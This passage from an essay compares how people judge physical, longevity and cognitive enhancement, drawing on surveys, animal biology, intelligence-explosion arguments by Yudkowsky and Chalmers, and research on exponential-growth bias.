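Many people probably assume that extra years of life would be years of illness. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* mentions the possibility that some of the people Pew surveyed expected longer lives to bring the ill health that older Americans have now. If so, they were turning down thirty more years of frailty. When a question doesn't specify how healthy the extra years would be, respondents can make different assumptions.

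Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested whether guaranteeing good health changes how long people want to live. *Bridging expectations and science* reports that without the guarantee, 65.3% wanted to live only to 85. With a guarantee of physical and mental health, 79.7% wanted to live beyond 120, and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely.

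These results support the popular claim for one kind of longer life, in which people stay well. But the guarantee covered the mind as well as the body, so people were accepting more than a physical enhancement. They also wanted to keep their memory and judgement for decades longer than humans normally do. Physical and cognitive enhancement are hard to separate here, because very few people would consider 150 years of life a benefit if they had dementia for the last 60.

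The guarantee of good health also makes comparisons with brain chips unfair. People deciding whether to refuse a chip have to consider surgery, infection and faulty software, but a guaranteed healthy life carries no comparable worries. If promising good health can raise support from a minority to a large majority, promising that a chip was harmless and removable might greatly increase support for it too.

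People may also want different things for themselves than for society. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes unpublished research in which Brian Earp and others asked 198 members of the British public to choose between imaginary worlds. Given a choice between 2 million people who each lived 100 years and 64 million who each lived 75, 69% chose the smaller population, even though the larger one would have had 24 times as many years of life in total. This preference weakened once lifespans passed about 150 years. People seemed to value living to 100 instead of 75 much more than adding decades to an already very long life.

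People who accept longer life also tend to expect it. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* compared supporters of life extension with students and online workers. Supporters rated the likelihood of life-extension techniques at about 90 on average, compared with about 40 and 45 in the other two groups. They also considered the techniques far more ethical. People may support life extension because they think it is feasible, or think it is feasible because they want it, and these ratings can't show which. If people's wishes also affect their expectations about intelligence, those who dislike the idea of smarter humans might underestimate the chance of producing them.

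### Acceptance is not grasp

Almost all of these studies measure whether people accept enhancements, not how well they understand them. The size of any gap in acceptance between physical and cognitive enhancement therefore can't show whether people understand stronger bodies better than smarter minds.

Even the comprehension checks in these studies mainly test recall. Immordino and colleagues gave people four statements about the vignette they had just read, all of them true, and excluded anyone who got two or more wrong. A person could pass by remembering that an implant improved memory and was not inheritable, without considering what people with better memories might do. Before reading the vignette, about 71% of respondents had never heard of human enhancement technologies or did not know much about them, so many were probably forming an opinion for the first time.

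*Human enhancement and personality* came closer to measuring how well people grasp enhancements by asking them to write down their assumptions about several of them. People wrote fewer assumptions about mind uploading, which would transfer a person's mind to a computer, than about genetic enhancement. The article suggests that mind uploading was harder to think about because it was the least realistic of the methods. This gives some support to the view that people struggle when they lack examples, but the comparison is between two unfamiliar technologies and is little help in comparing physical with cognitive enhancement. The number of assumptions a person writes down is also a poor measure of how good they are.

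Pew Research Center's focus groups showed that ordinary people can reason about the consequences of enhancement when they have time to talk. Every group easily listed advantages and disadvantages. One woman thought that if she lived to 120 she could start two more careers. A man in Phoenix worried that a chip would turn "normal Dave" into the smartest person in the room, and that nobody could argue with his wife if he remembered every word she had said. Another participant thought synthetic blood might start something like an arms race. These are sensible predictions about a world with enhanced people. To test whether people grasp cognitive self-enhancement, a researcher would have to ask what someone made smarter by a chip might invent next.

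In Pew's 2022 survey, only 24% of Americans expected people's judgement and decision-making to improve if brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking became widespread. Another 42% expected no difference, and 31% expected them to get worse. Somewhat more people expected benefits from the other technologies: 32% thought exoskeletons would improve working conditions, and 39% thought gene editing would improve people's quality of life. The low expectations of brain chips may mean that people underrate cognitive enhancement, but some respondents may have recognised that thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking better.

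## What other species show about strength, lifespan and intelligence

Familiar animals may make stronger and longer-lived humans easier to picture than smarter ones. But animals are a less direct guide than they seem to whether smarter humans are possible.

### Chimpanzee muscle

Chimpanzees have a reputation for enormous strength, partly because early tests suggested they were three to four times as strong as men of the same weight. *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* recommends scepticism about these results because the methods were flawed and nobody replicated them. O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution* and estimated that chimpanzees are about 1.5 times as strong as humans relative to body mass.

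When they looked for the cause, they found that single muscle fibres from the two species performed similarly, but about 67% of the fibres in chimpanzee muscle were fast-twitch, the powerful kind that people rely on for sprinting. Human muscle has more slow-twitch fibres, which are weaker but tire less easily. In computer simulations, a chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times the maximum force and power of a human muscle of similar size.

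Bonobos seem to be strong for the same reason. Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025), in *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, compared 85 fibres from young men with 49 from a bonobo that had died of heart failure. The human and bonobo fibres produced about the same power for their volume. One bonobo is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the work on chimpanzees.

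A test of whole-body strength found a larger gap. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* describes a test in which 42 people, five chimpanzees and six macaques pulled a handle to raise a weight. The people, who included university basketball players and professional climbers, lifted only about half as much as the animals. But *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on the study, warns that the apparatus may have suited the animals' build better, and that the animals may have tried harder because they were pulling for food.

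A chimpanzee is therefore perhaps one and a half times to twice as strong as a human, but much weaker than Captain America. O'Neill and colleagues propose that human ancestors lost power over the past 7–8 million years because natural selection favoured muscles that could repeat a movement using little energy. Queeno, Reiser and colleagues (2023), in *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content*, connect the shift to slow fibres in the hips and legs with the human way of walking and running. Someone who acquired chimpanzee muscle would presumably sprint faster but tire sooner on a long walk.

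### Whales that live for two centuries

The bowhead whale can live for over 200 years, longer than any other mammal. Works in Progress' *Learning about longevity from long-lived animals* reports that in 2007 hunters off Alaska killed a bowhead that already had a Victorian harpoon in its neck, so it must have been at least 120 years old.

Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, investigated how these whales avoid cancer. A bowhead can weigh 80 tonnes, so it has far more cells than a person, and it lives much longer, which gives those cells more time to become cancerous. Whale cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to turn cancerous, although the researchers had thought they might need more. The whales seem to avoid cancer because their cells acquire fewer mutations. Their cells repair broken DNA more efficiently and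 accurately than human cells do.

Whale cells also contain unusually large amounts of a protein called CIRBP. When the researchers added the whale version to human cells, the cells became better at repairing DNA. Fruit flies with extra CIRBP lived longer and withstood radiation better. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, note that the human version of the protein also lengthened the flies' lives, so people already have a gene that might help them. Paniagua and Joyce suggest trying extra CIRBP in mice.

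The whale is evidence that DNA repair can be improved. Vera Gorbunova, one of the study's leaders, says in Nathan Shock Centers' *From Nature to The New York Times* that people used to think it was "already optimal". The connection between DNA repair and long life also appears in rodents. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* describes a comparison of 20 species, with maximum lifespans from 3 to over 40 years, in which the longer-lived species were better at repairing breaks in their DNA.

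The bowhead is a mammal that can live for two centuries, but that doesn't prove a human could. Its long life may depend on its size, slow metabolism, cold habitat and many genes working together, and a single gene may do very little in another species. Naked mole rats can live for almost 40 years. In 2023, Gorbunova's laboratory gave mice the mole rats' gene for making very long chains of hyaluronic acid, a sugar that cushions tissue. The mice had less cancer, but *Hyaluronic Acid Could Cut Cancer Risk* reports that they lived only 4.4% longer, or about six weeks for a mouse that would have died at two and a half.

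A trait that helps one animal can harm another. Lobsters have plenty of telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of DNA, which otherwise shorten each time a cell divides. When researchers switched on telomerase throughout the bodies of mice, the mice developed more cancers. The extra telomerase did lengthen the lives of mice that researchers had also engineered to resist cancer, according to Works in Progress.

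Whales that live 200 years make it easy to imagine a human living that long, but someone who readily accepts the idea for that reason may not have considered how difficult it would be to achieve in a human body.

### The ape-to-human argument

Since there is no smarter species to play the part of the whale, people who expect an intelligence explosion often compare humans with apes instead. They argue that a greater mind could stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. The argument goes like this:

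1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 7–8 million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms.
2. Since then, human brains have changed only modestly. They are three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and work somewhat differently.
3. Humans have vastly more power than chimpanzees. They have walked on the Moon, and whether chimpanzees survive depends largely on them.
4. The change in brains produced the difference in power.
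5. There is no reason to think that human brains are the best possible.
6. Another modest change could therefore produce another vast increase in power.

The blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the comparison between humans and other animals "pretty compelling", but goes on to question it. Even if the comparison holds, it shows only that much greater minds are possible and would be powerful. It doesn't show that such minds would arrive quickly, since apes did not become human by redesigning themselves.

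In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement to the brain had been ten times as hard as the last, human evolution would have slowed drastically, and he sees no sign in the fossil record that it did. He reasons that if natural selection could make steady progress without foresight, minds that deliberately improved themselves should make faster and faster progress. He admits that the fossil evidence is hard to quantify.

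He also argues from the growth of the brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the brain to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had been of little value, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain and used the saved energy elsewhere, for example in the immune system. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. This is a good argument about the past, but it shows only that extra thinking led to more surviving children. A brain that was better at outwitting rivals would have spread even if it was no better at inventing things.

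### What changed in the brain

Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species. A cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* says the cow is no smarter. The number of neurons is a better guide. In most mammals neurons grow larger as brains do, but in primates most stay small, so more of them fit. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

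| Species | Neurons in the brain |
|---|---|
| Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees | 20–40 billion |
| *Homo habilis* (extinct) | Perhaps 40 billion |
| *Homo erectus* (extinct) | About 60 billion |
| Modern humans | 86 billion |

People have roughly two to four times as many neurons as the other great apes, which supports the claim that the change was modest. But the increase may have required technology. An ape's brain uses about 9% of its calories, and an ape may already have to spend eight hours a day looking for food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks human ancestors could support more neurons only because they learned to cook, about 1.5 million years ago, which gave them more calories from the same food.

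The number of neurons can't be the whole difference either. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain were all it took, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works. Among people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and the mathematician John von Neumann does not seem to have needed an unusually large brain. The second step of the argument, that the change was modest, may therefore be wrong. Small changes in size could have accompanied a great deal of reorganisation, which anyone who wanted to repeat the process would first have to identify.

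### Knowledge that builds up

The most serious objection is to the fourth step. A chimpanzee has to learn most of what it knows within its own lifetime, while a person can start from what earlier generations discovered. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans owe their power mainly to this accumulated knowledge. He thinks individual humans are distinctive in their ability to learn language, copy others and cooperate. Chimpanzees have beaten humans on some tests of working memory, which fits Kelly's view that species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

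History supports Vinding. An early human raised today could presumably learn physics, but nobody could have taught it to her in her own time. Humans therefore went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brain. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, which belongs to an individual and has barely changed over historical time, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other aids, which has grown enormously. They conclude that machines would probably overtake human techne gradually.

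Vinding makes the same point in *When Machines Improve Machines* with a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would be no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. They could try to improve these machines, but he estimates that most already run at 15–40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows. A machine at 40% can double its efficiency only once, and one at 15% only twice.

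Yudkowsky replies that brains and culture depend on each other. He thinks chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. Culture may explain why human power grew so much after human brains had evolved, but only human brains could use that culture. The fourth step is too simple because it attributes this growth to the brain alone, but the change in the brain was still necessary.

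The objection is also weaker as an argument against rapid progress. Early humans had to wait thousands of years for knowledge to accumulate, but a much smarter human born today would have libraries and laboratories from the start. She could use only as much energy as power stations supplied, but that limit would not prevent her from designing a better drug.

### Can the step happen twice?

A second objection is that the change from apes to humans may have crossed a threshold that can be crossed only once. Vinding calls it a change from zero to one. People went from having no physics to predicting the movements of the planets, and a greater mind could only make those predictions slightly more accurate. Similarly, nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time.

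However, people may be only just over the threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, and each child has to start again. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who could copy complete skills into one another's minds, as AIs might. He then objects to his own reply, since sharing 1% of knowledge instead of none could matter far more than sharing 99% instead of 1%. Against this, he points to the printing press, which seems to have brought greater gains than speech or writing even though people already had both. If so, an improvement can be revolutionary without starting from zero, although the gains from printing took centuries to arrive.

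General reasoning may be another threshold. Chimpanzees can't grasp the number thirty-seven, while people can reason about almost anything, including minds unlike their own. Vinding quotes Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish lack abstract thought, so people need not be equally baffled by a greater mind. But people don't always understand what they could in principle. Many have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and a mind that found the hardest mathematics as easy as counting would have a large advantage over them.

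Vinding also uses chess to question Yudkowsky's scale of minds, which puts the village idiot close to Einstein and leaves a vast space above both. Elo ratings predict how often one chess player will beat another. A beginner may be rated 300, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. By some estimates, perfect play would be rated about 3,600. The gap between beginner and champion is therefore more than three times the gap between champion and perfect play.

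This suggests that the human range can be wide with little room above it, at least in a game with fixed rules. Even so, a player rated 700 points lower would score only about 1.5% against the stronger one, so the champion would lose almost every game to a perfect player.

### The limits of neurons

The fifth step is that there is no reason to think human brains are the best possible. But physics may prevent them from becoming much better. Signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, so the parts of a larger brain take longer to communicate. Thickening the axons, the fibres that carry these signals, would help, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster.

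Making neurons smaller creates a different problem. Neurons send signals by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and heat can open a channel at random. One random opening has little effect in a neuron with many channels, but a very thin axon has so few that it may set off a false signal. The smallest axons in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second. Scientific American reports that if they were slightly thinner, they would misfire more than 100 times a second. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, concludes that some of the brain's axons are close to the physical limit.

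Natural selection may also have made the easy improvements already. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, described the brain as a local optimum, meaning that any small change would make it worse, although a very different design might be better. The name comes from the story "Flowers for Algernon", in which the hero's new intelligence doesn't last. On this view, a simple pill that made people smarter would probably have a drawback, because otherwise evolution would have produced the same effect.

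But, as Bostrom and Ord argued, plentiful food and caesareans have removed some of the old limits on brain size. If someone burns 1,500 calories a day at rest, her brain uses about 300 of them. A brain that used twice as much would need another 300 calories, roughly the amount in a cheese sandwich. A hunter-gatherer might have starved for lack of those calories, but most scientists could easily get them.

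But difficult births may not have been the main limit on human brain size. Yudkowsky notes that some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Human brains may instead have stopped growing because larger ones no longer helped people leave more descendants.

Technology could avoid the limits of neurons. A neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, while a computer processor can perform millions of steps in that time. Computer chips also have problems with heat and noise, but engineers can start again with a new design, whereas evolution can only modify existing brains. This fits Hutter's view that biology would limit people who enhanced their own brains more than it would limit machines.

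### The missing species

In a 2013 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan said of superintelligence, "I'll believe it when I see it." He argued that observation is a better guide than imagination, and that existing creatures show no tendency to make themselves smarter. He said that even people with high IQs who study intelligence for a living don't seem to become more intelligent.

His observation about researchers is correct, but they have never had a good way to alter their own brains, so we can infer little from their failure about what would happen if they had one. The absence of a smarter species is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species able to ask the question would find nothing smarter on its planet whether the limit of intelligence lay just above it or far beyond.

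Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years, and some have larger brains than people, but humans are the only living species to have developed science. High intelligence must be difficult for natural selection to produce, or useful only in unusual conditions. That should lower expectations of easy improvements to the human brain.

Evidence from other species should have much less effect on expectations of machines. A commenter called Carl replied to Caplan that technology often far exceeds anything in biology, citing spacecraft and fibre-optic cables. The fastest bird, the peregrine falcon, dives at about 0.09 kilometres per second, while NASA's X-43 aircraft flew more than thirty times as fast, so someone who judged the limits of flight by looking at birds would have greatly underestimated them.

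Carl also saw room for improvement within human biology. Many genetic variants affect intelligence, and nobody has all the favourable ones. He argued that a person with all of them would be much more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. His argument assumes that the variants would still help when combined, and the mice with extra telomerase give some reason to doubt that.

A species smarter than humans would have helped researchers as well as stimulating the imagination. Researchers who want people to live longer can take cells from a bowhead whale, find out what they do differently and try the same thing in human cells. There is no such animal for intelligence, so researchers who want to make people smarter have to learn from differences among humans and between humans and apes.

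## Experience of improving bodies and minds, and of compounding gains

No animal can show people what a smarter human would be like, but most people have become fitter by exercising and better at thinking by going to school. Experiences like these may partly shape their expectations about enhancement.

### How large the familiar gains are

Drugs can make a healthy body much stronger within weeks. In 1996 Shalender Bhasin and colleagues reported a trial in which healthy men received weekly injections of testosterone or a placebo for ten weeks. On average, men who took testosterone without exercising added 9 kilograms to their bench press. Those who also lifted weights added 22 kilograms to their bench press and 38 to their squat. Life expectancy has risen more slowly but by a greater proportion, from about 32 years worldwide in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data. Much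 of that rise came from fewer children dying.

No drug is known to improve a healthy mind as much. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate improved performance on cognitive tests by about 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, the gains would be roughly three points for methylphenidate and two for modafinil.

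School has a larger effect because it lasts for years. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek estimated that IQ scores have risen worldwide by about 2.8 points a decade since 1909, or nearly two standard deviations in a century. Over the past two centuries, the share of adults who can read has risen from about one in eight to nearly seven in eight.

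People therefore have plenty of experience of cognitive gains, but the largest ones are hard to notice. A man who adds 22 kilograms to his bench press can see the gain on the barbell, but a generation that scores higher on IQ tests than its grandparents did sees no change, because everyone's scores have risen together and test designers keep resetting the average to 100.

People know of a drug that makes healthy bodies much stronger, but the cognitive gains they know about came from teaching and better living conditions. Given the drugs that exist, someone who believes in strength drugs can reasonably doubt that a pill would make her much smarter, but the limits of existing drugs are a poor reason to doubt that a better one is possible.

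### Beliefs about whether intelligence can change

Some people may doubt cognitive enhancement because they think intelligence is fixed. Psychologists usually measure this belief by asking how much people agree with three statements: that you can't change your intelligence very much, that you have a certain amount of it and can't do much to change it, and that you can learn new things but can't change your basic intelligence.

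Thomas and Sarnecka (2015), in *Exploring the relation between people’s theories of intelligence and beliefs about brain*, put these statements to 193 adults in an online survey. The average score was 2.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the firmest belief that intelligence is fixed. They classed 62 people as believing intelligence is fixed, 81 as believing it can change, and 50 as neutral. More educated people were slightly more likely to consider intelligence fixed.

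The survey also included 34 broader questions about intelligence and the brain. Answers to the three standard statements clustered towards the two ends of the scale, but answers to the broader questions formed a bell curve, so the belief is probably a matter of degree.

The three statements don't mention drugs, implants or genes, so it is unclear what this belief implies about enhancement. A person might agree with all three because she thinks study can't raise her intelligence, and still expect gene editing to do so. Thomas and Sarnecka found that people who considered intelligence fixed were more likely to think it had a biological basis, which could make a biological method seem more promising to them. In the Austrian survey of 2023, the belief made no difference to whether people would enhance their own intelligence. To explain why people treat body and mind differently, researchers would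 also need to know how fixed people think strength is, which the survey did not measure.

### When each gain helps produce the next

A year of school or a course of testosterone is a single improvement, but in cognitive self-enhancement each improvement helps produce the next. The most important question is therefore whether each gain is smaller or larger than the last.

Suppose the biochemist's first drug adds 10 points to her ability to design drugs, and each later drug adds r times as much as the one before. The points are hypothetical, since real IQ points can't be added this way. After n drugs, her total gain is 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or 10n if r is 1.

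| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 41 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 | Just under 20 | 65 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | Just under 20 | 88 | 200 | 1,867 |

With r = 0.5 her total gain never passes 20 points, and with r = 0.9 it never passes 100. With r = 1 she gains 10 points every round, and with r = 1.2 each gain is 20% larger than the last. Yet after two rounds, the totals for r = 0.9 and r = 1.2 differ by only three points. Someone who had seen only the first two drugs would find it hard to tell whether her total gain would level off or grow faster and faster.

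Improvement might also be continuous. A simple formula for this is dI/dt = cIᵏ, where I is ability, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, c is a positive constant and k is how strongly current ability affects the rate of improvement. The next table assumes that ability starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a year.

| k | Years to double | Years to reach 4 times | Years to reach 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
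| 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

If k is below 1, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If k equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date, which is year 10 for k = 2. Nothing real can become infinite, so the formula must stop being accurate before then, but ability could rise very far first.

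r and k are related but not interchangeable. If every round takes the same time, r = 1 corresponds to k = 0, because ability rises by a fixed amount each round, and a constant r above 1 corresponds to k = 1, because growth is exponential. No value of k matches r = 0.5, since growth under the formula with k never levels off. To match a k above 1, r would have to keep rising or the rounds keep getting shorter.

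In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes a machine that takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each successor does the same in half the time, so the second round takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times shrink just as the gains do when r = 0.5, so they never total more than four years, and an infinite number of rounds would fit into that period. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the process, but he thinks it could still go far beyond human intelligence.

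### What would keep the process going

Chalmers identified the assumption on which Good's argument most depends and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the biochemist's case, r would have to be at least 1. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence would increase more than 100-fold in 49 generations.

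The thesis could fail in several ways. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% increase leads to one of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it started. But Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for long enough to reach superintelligence.

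Yudkowsky's question about returns on cognitive reinvestment is much the same. He illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average, which plays the same part as r. While this number was below 1, the reaction levelled off each time the physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little further. When the number reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut it down 28 minutes later.

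The reaction grew this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same value of r can produce slow or very fast growth, depending on how long a round takes. A human loop that had to wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up could have a higher r than a machine loop and still grow far more slowly. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands intelligence that well.

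### The case for diminishing returns

One reason to expect r to be below 1 is that easy discoveries tend to come first. Yudkowsky sets out a strong form of this argument, although he doesn't accept it. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes many times more computing power than the last. If the return on work is its base-10 logarithm, each tenfold increase in work adds only 1 to the return. A million units of work then return 6. Reinvesting the 6 gives 1,000,006 units, which return 6.0000026, so the second round adds almost nothing. In such a world, millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would.

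Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. A self-improving process could also keep advancing as improvements became harder, but only if its research ability grew faster with each generation than the difficulty of the next improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the fundamental tension in predicting how far AI will speed up science.

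In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) considers an intelligence explosion unlikely and argues that the case for it depends on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions". He defines an explosion strictly, as machine intelligence growing at an accelerating rate and causing a break in human history. A steady gain of 10 points a round would not meet this definition, though it would still produce enormously more capable minds if the rounds were short.

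Yudkowsky replies that past progress is a poor guide to what happens when minds can improve themselves. Agriculture, science and computers all led to further discoveries, but nobody could use those discoveries to enlarge their brain or speed up its neurons. The world economy has still grown roughly exponentially, like a chain reaction with a multiplication factor slightly above 1. Adding better brains to the loop might raise that factor, although he has to assume that better brains would be fairly easy to design.

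For existing drugs, diminishing returns look much more likely. A pill worth three IQ points would hardly help the biochemist discover a second pill, let alone a better one. For future methods, nobody knows the value of r, and a small error in estimating it changes the total greatly. Ten rounds give 159 points with r = 1.1 and 426 with r = 1.3. After twenty rounds, the totals are 573 and 6,302. *From AGI to ASI* warns that average predictions may not be much use to decision-makers when growth compounds like this.

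### Strength and lifespan in the same model

For strength, k is close to zero, because being stronger hardly helps anyone to develop the next muscle drug.

Chalmers calls a capacity self-amplifying if having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability may be self-amplifying, because a better programmer can write a program that is better at programming. Strength is not, but it could still rise very quickly if a self-amplifying capacity drove it. For example, much smarter biochemists might develop one muscle drug after another. Expecting an intelligence explosion is therefore a reason to take the idea of much stronger humans more seriously too.

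A longer healthy life would have a small effect on research. If a scientist trains until she is 30 and retires at 65, ten more healthy years would extend her working life from 35 years to 45, an increase of 29% for the same amount of training. If some of her extra work led to another treatment, one improvement would have helped produce the next. But a scientist who started work today would not reach those extra years for 35 years, while a drug that improved her reasoning could help from the day she took it.

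### How people judge compounding growth

Someone who realised that gains in intelligence might compound could still underestimate how large they would become. Exponential-growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant proportion. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 148 in 1974, and asked them to predict its value in 1979. Continuing the pattern gives 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of that.

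Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that people typically continued such series as though the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size. Someone who used exactly a fifth of the true exponent would have expected the pollution index to reach only about 400. Showing people more of the series did not help. Timmers and Wagenaar had earlier reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people judged falling series better, but only about a quarter answered correctly when they saw the falling series as numbers.

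The 1975 experiment became a standard reference, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and warns researchers not to trust well-known evidence blindly. The case for the bias no longer depends on that experiment.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans. They paid people for accurate answers about investments and let them use calculators or ask friends, but 96% still underestimated compound growth. About a third ignored compounding completely, as if interest never earned interest. Three-quarters could calculate growth over a single period correctly, so their difficulty was with compounding over several periods. The bias did not vary with age or education. People who compounded correctly had 55–90% more savings than those who ignored compounding, even after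 adjusting for income and education.

Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, asked 354 American adults about savings and prices. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, about an imaginary epidemic. Participants in both studies were asked to estimate the answers without a calculator.

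| Question | Correct answer | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 in savings after 30 years at 10% interest | $523,482 | $125,000 |
| Price of a $30,000 car after 30 years of 10% inflation | $523,482 | $120,000 |
| 974 infections after 30 days of 26% daily growth | About 1 million | 15,000 |
| 974 infections after 30 days of doubling every three days | About 1 million | 256,000 |

The estimate for the car is exactly what you get by adding $3,000 a year without compounding. When people had a calculator, the median answer rose to $300,000 for the savings but only $150,000 for the car, although the calculation was the same. How well people did the arithmetic seems to have depended on what they thought was growing.

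The wording mattered even more for the students, whose estimates were about 17 times higher when they heard how often infections doubled than when they heard the daily growth rate. They made these estimates in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth. More than four-fifths of them thought most other participants had guessed too low, but knowing about the bias did not protect them from it. They also greatly underestimated how many infections a country could avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. People who make this mistake about infections would probably also miss how much depends on whether r is 1.1 or 1.3.

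### Whether instruction helps

Instruction has had mixed results. Levy and Tasoff gave some participants a graph designed to correct the bias, but it had no effect. Foltice had more success with a five-to-ten-minute tutorial in which half the participants learned the formula and half used interactive charts. Both groups' estimates became much more accurate, even without a calculator, and people who had not known how to do the calculation improved most.

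*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested even shorter lessons on Americans early in the pandemic. Without help, people underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as if they assumed that cases rose by the same number each day. Three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days made another group's estimates more accurate.

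In another experiment, all participants knew the current number of cases and how often it doubled, and had to predict the number 15 days later. Those who first estimated the number at three-day intervals gave final answers 173% higher than those who made a single guess, and were more willing to support a lockdown. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* likewise reports that a short educational message in Germany reduced the bias and increased support for social distancing.

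Lammers and colleagues suggest that their lessons worked where earlier ones had failed because the virus was in the news and threatened people personally. They mention evidence from Israel that living through very high inflation in the early 1980s made people more receptive to this kind of correction. Experience of fast compounding may therefore help people learn, but few have experienced it in anything cognitive.

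### The same mistake about body and mind

Exponential-growth bias affects judgements of savings, prices, pollution and infections, so it presumably applies to any compounding quantity. People would probably also underestimate strength that grew by 10% a year, so the bias can't by itself explain why they would respond differently to stronger bodies and smarter minds. Foltice's comparison of savings with car prices leaves open the possibility that the bias is worse for some topics than for others, but none of these experiments compared physical with cognitive gains.

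The bias could contribute to a difference if intelligence compounds and strength doesn't. Someone who assumes that every round adds 10 points will be roughly right about strength. For intelligence with r = 1.2, she will expect a total gain of 100 points after ten rounds, but the actual gain will be 260.

But if r is 0.5, she will still expect 100 points, while the true figure will be just under 20. Extrapolating linearly would then make her overrate self-enhancement. Whether the public underrates an intelligence explosion for this reason therefore depends on r, which psychologists can't discover by testing the public.

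These experiments also made the task easier than it is in real life, because they told participants how fast the quantity was growing or showed them enough of the series to work it out. Someone who hears about a pill that makes scientists smarter first has to notice that the gains could compound, because those scientists might invent a better pill.

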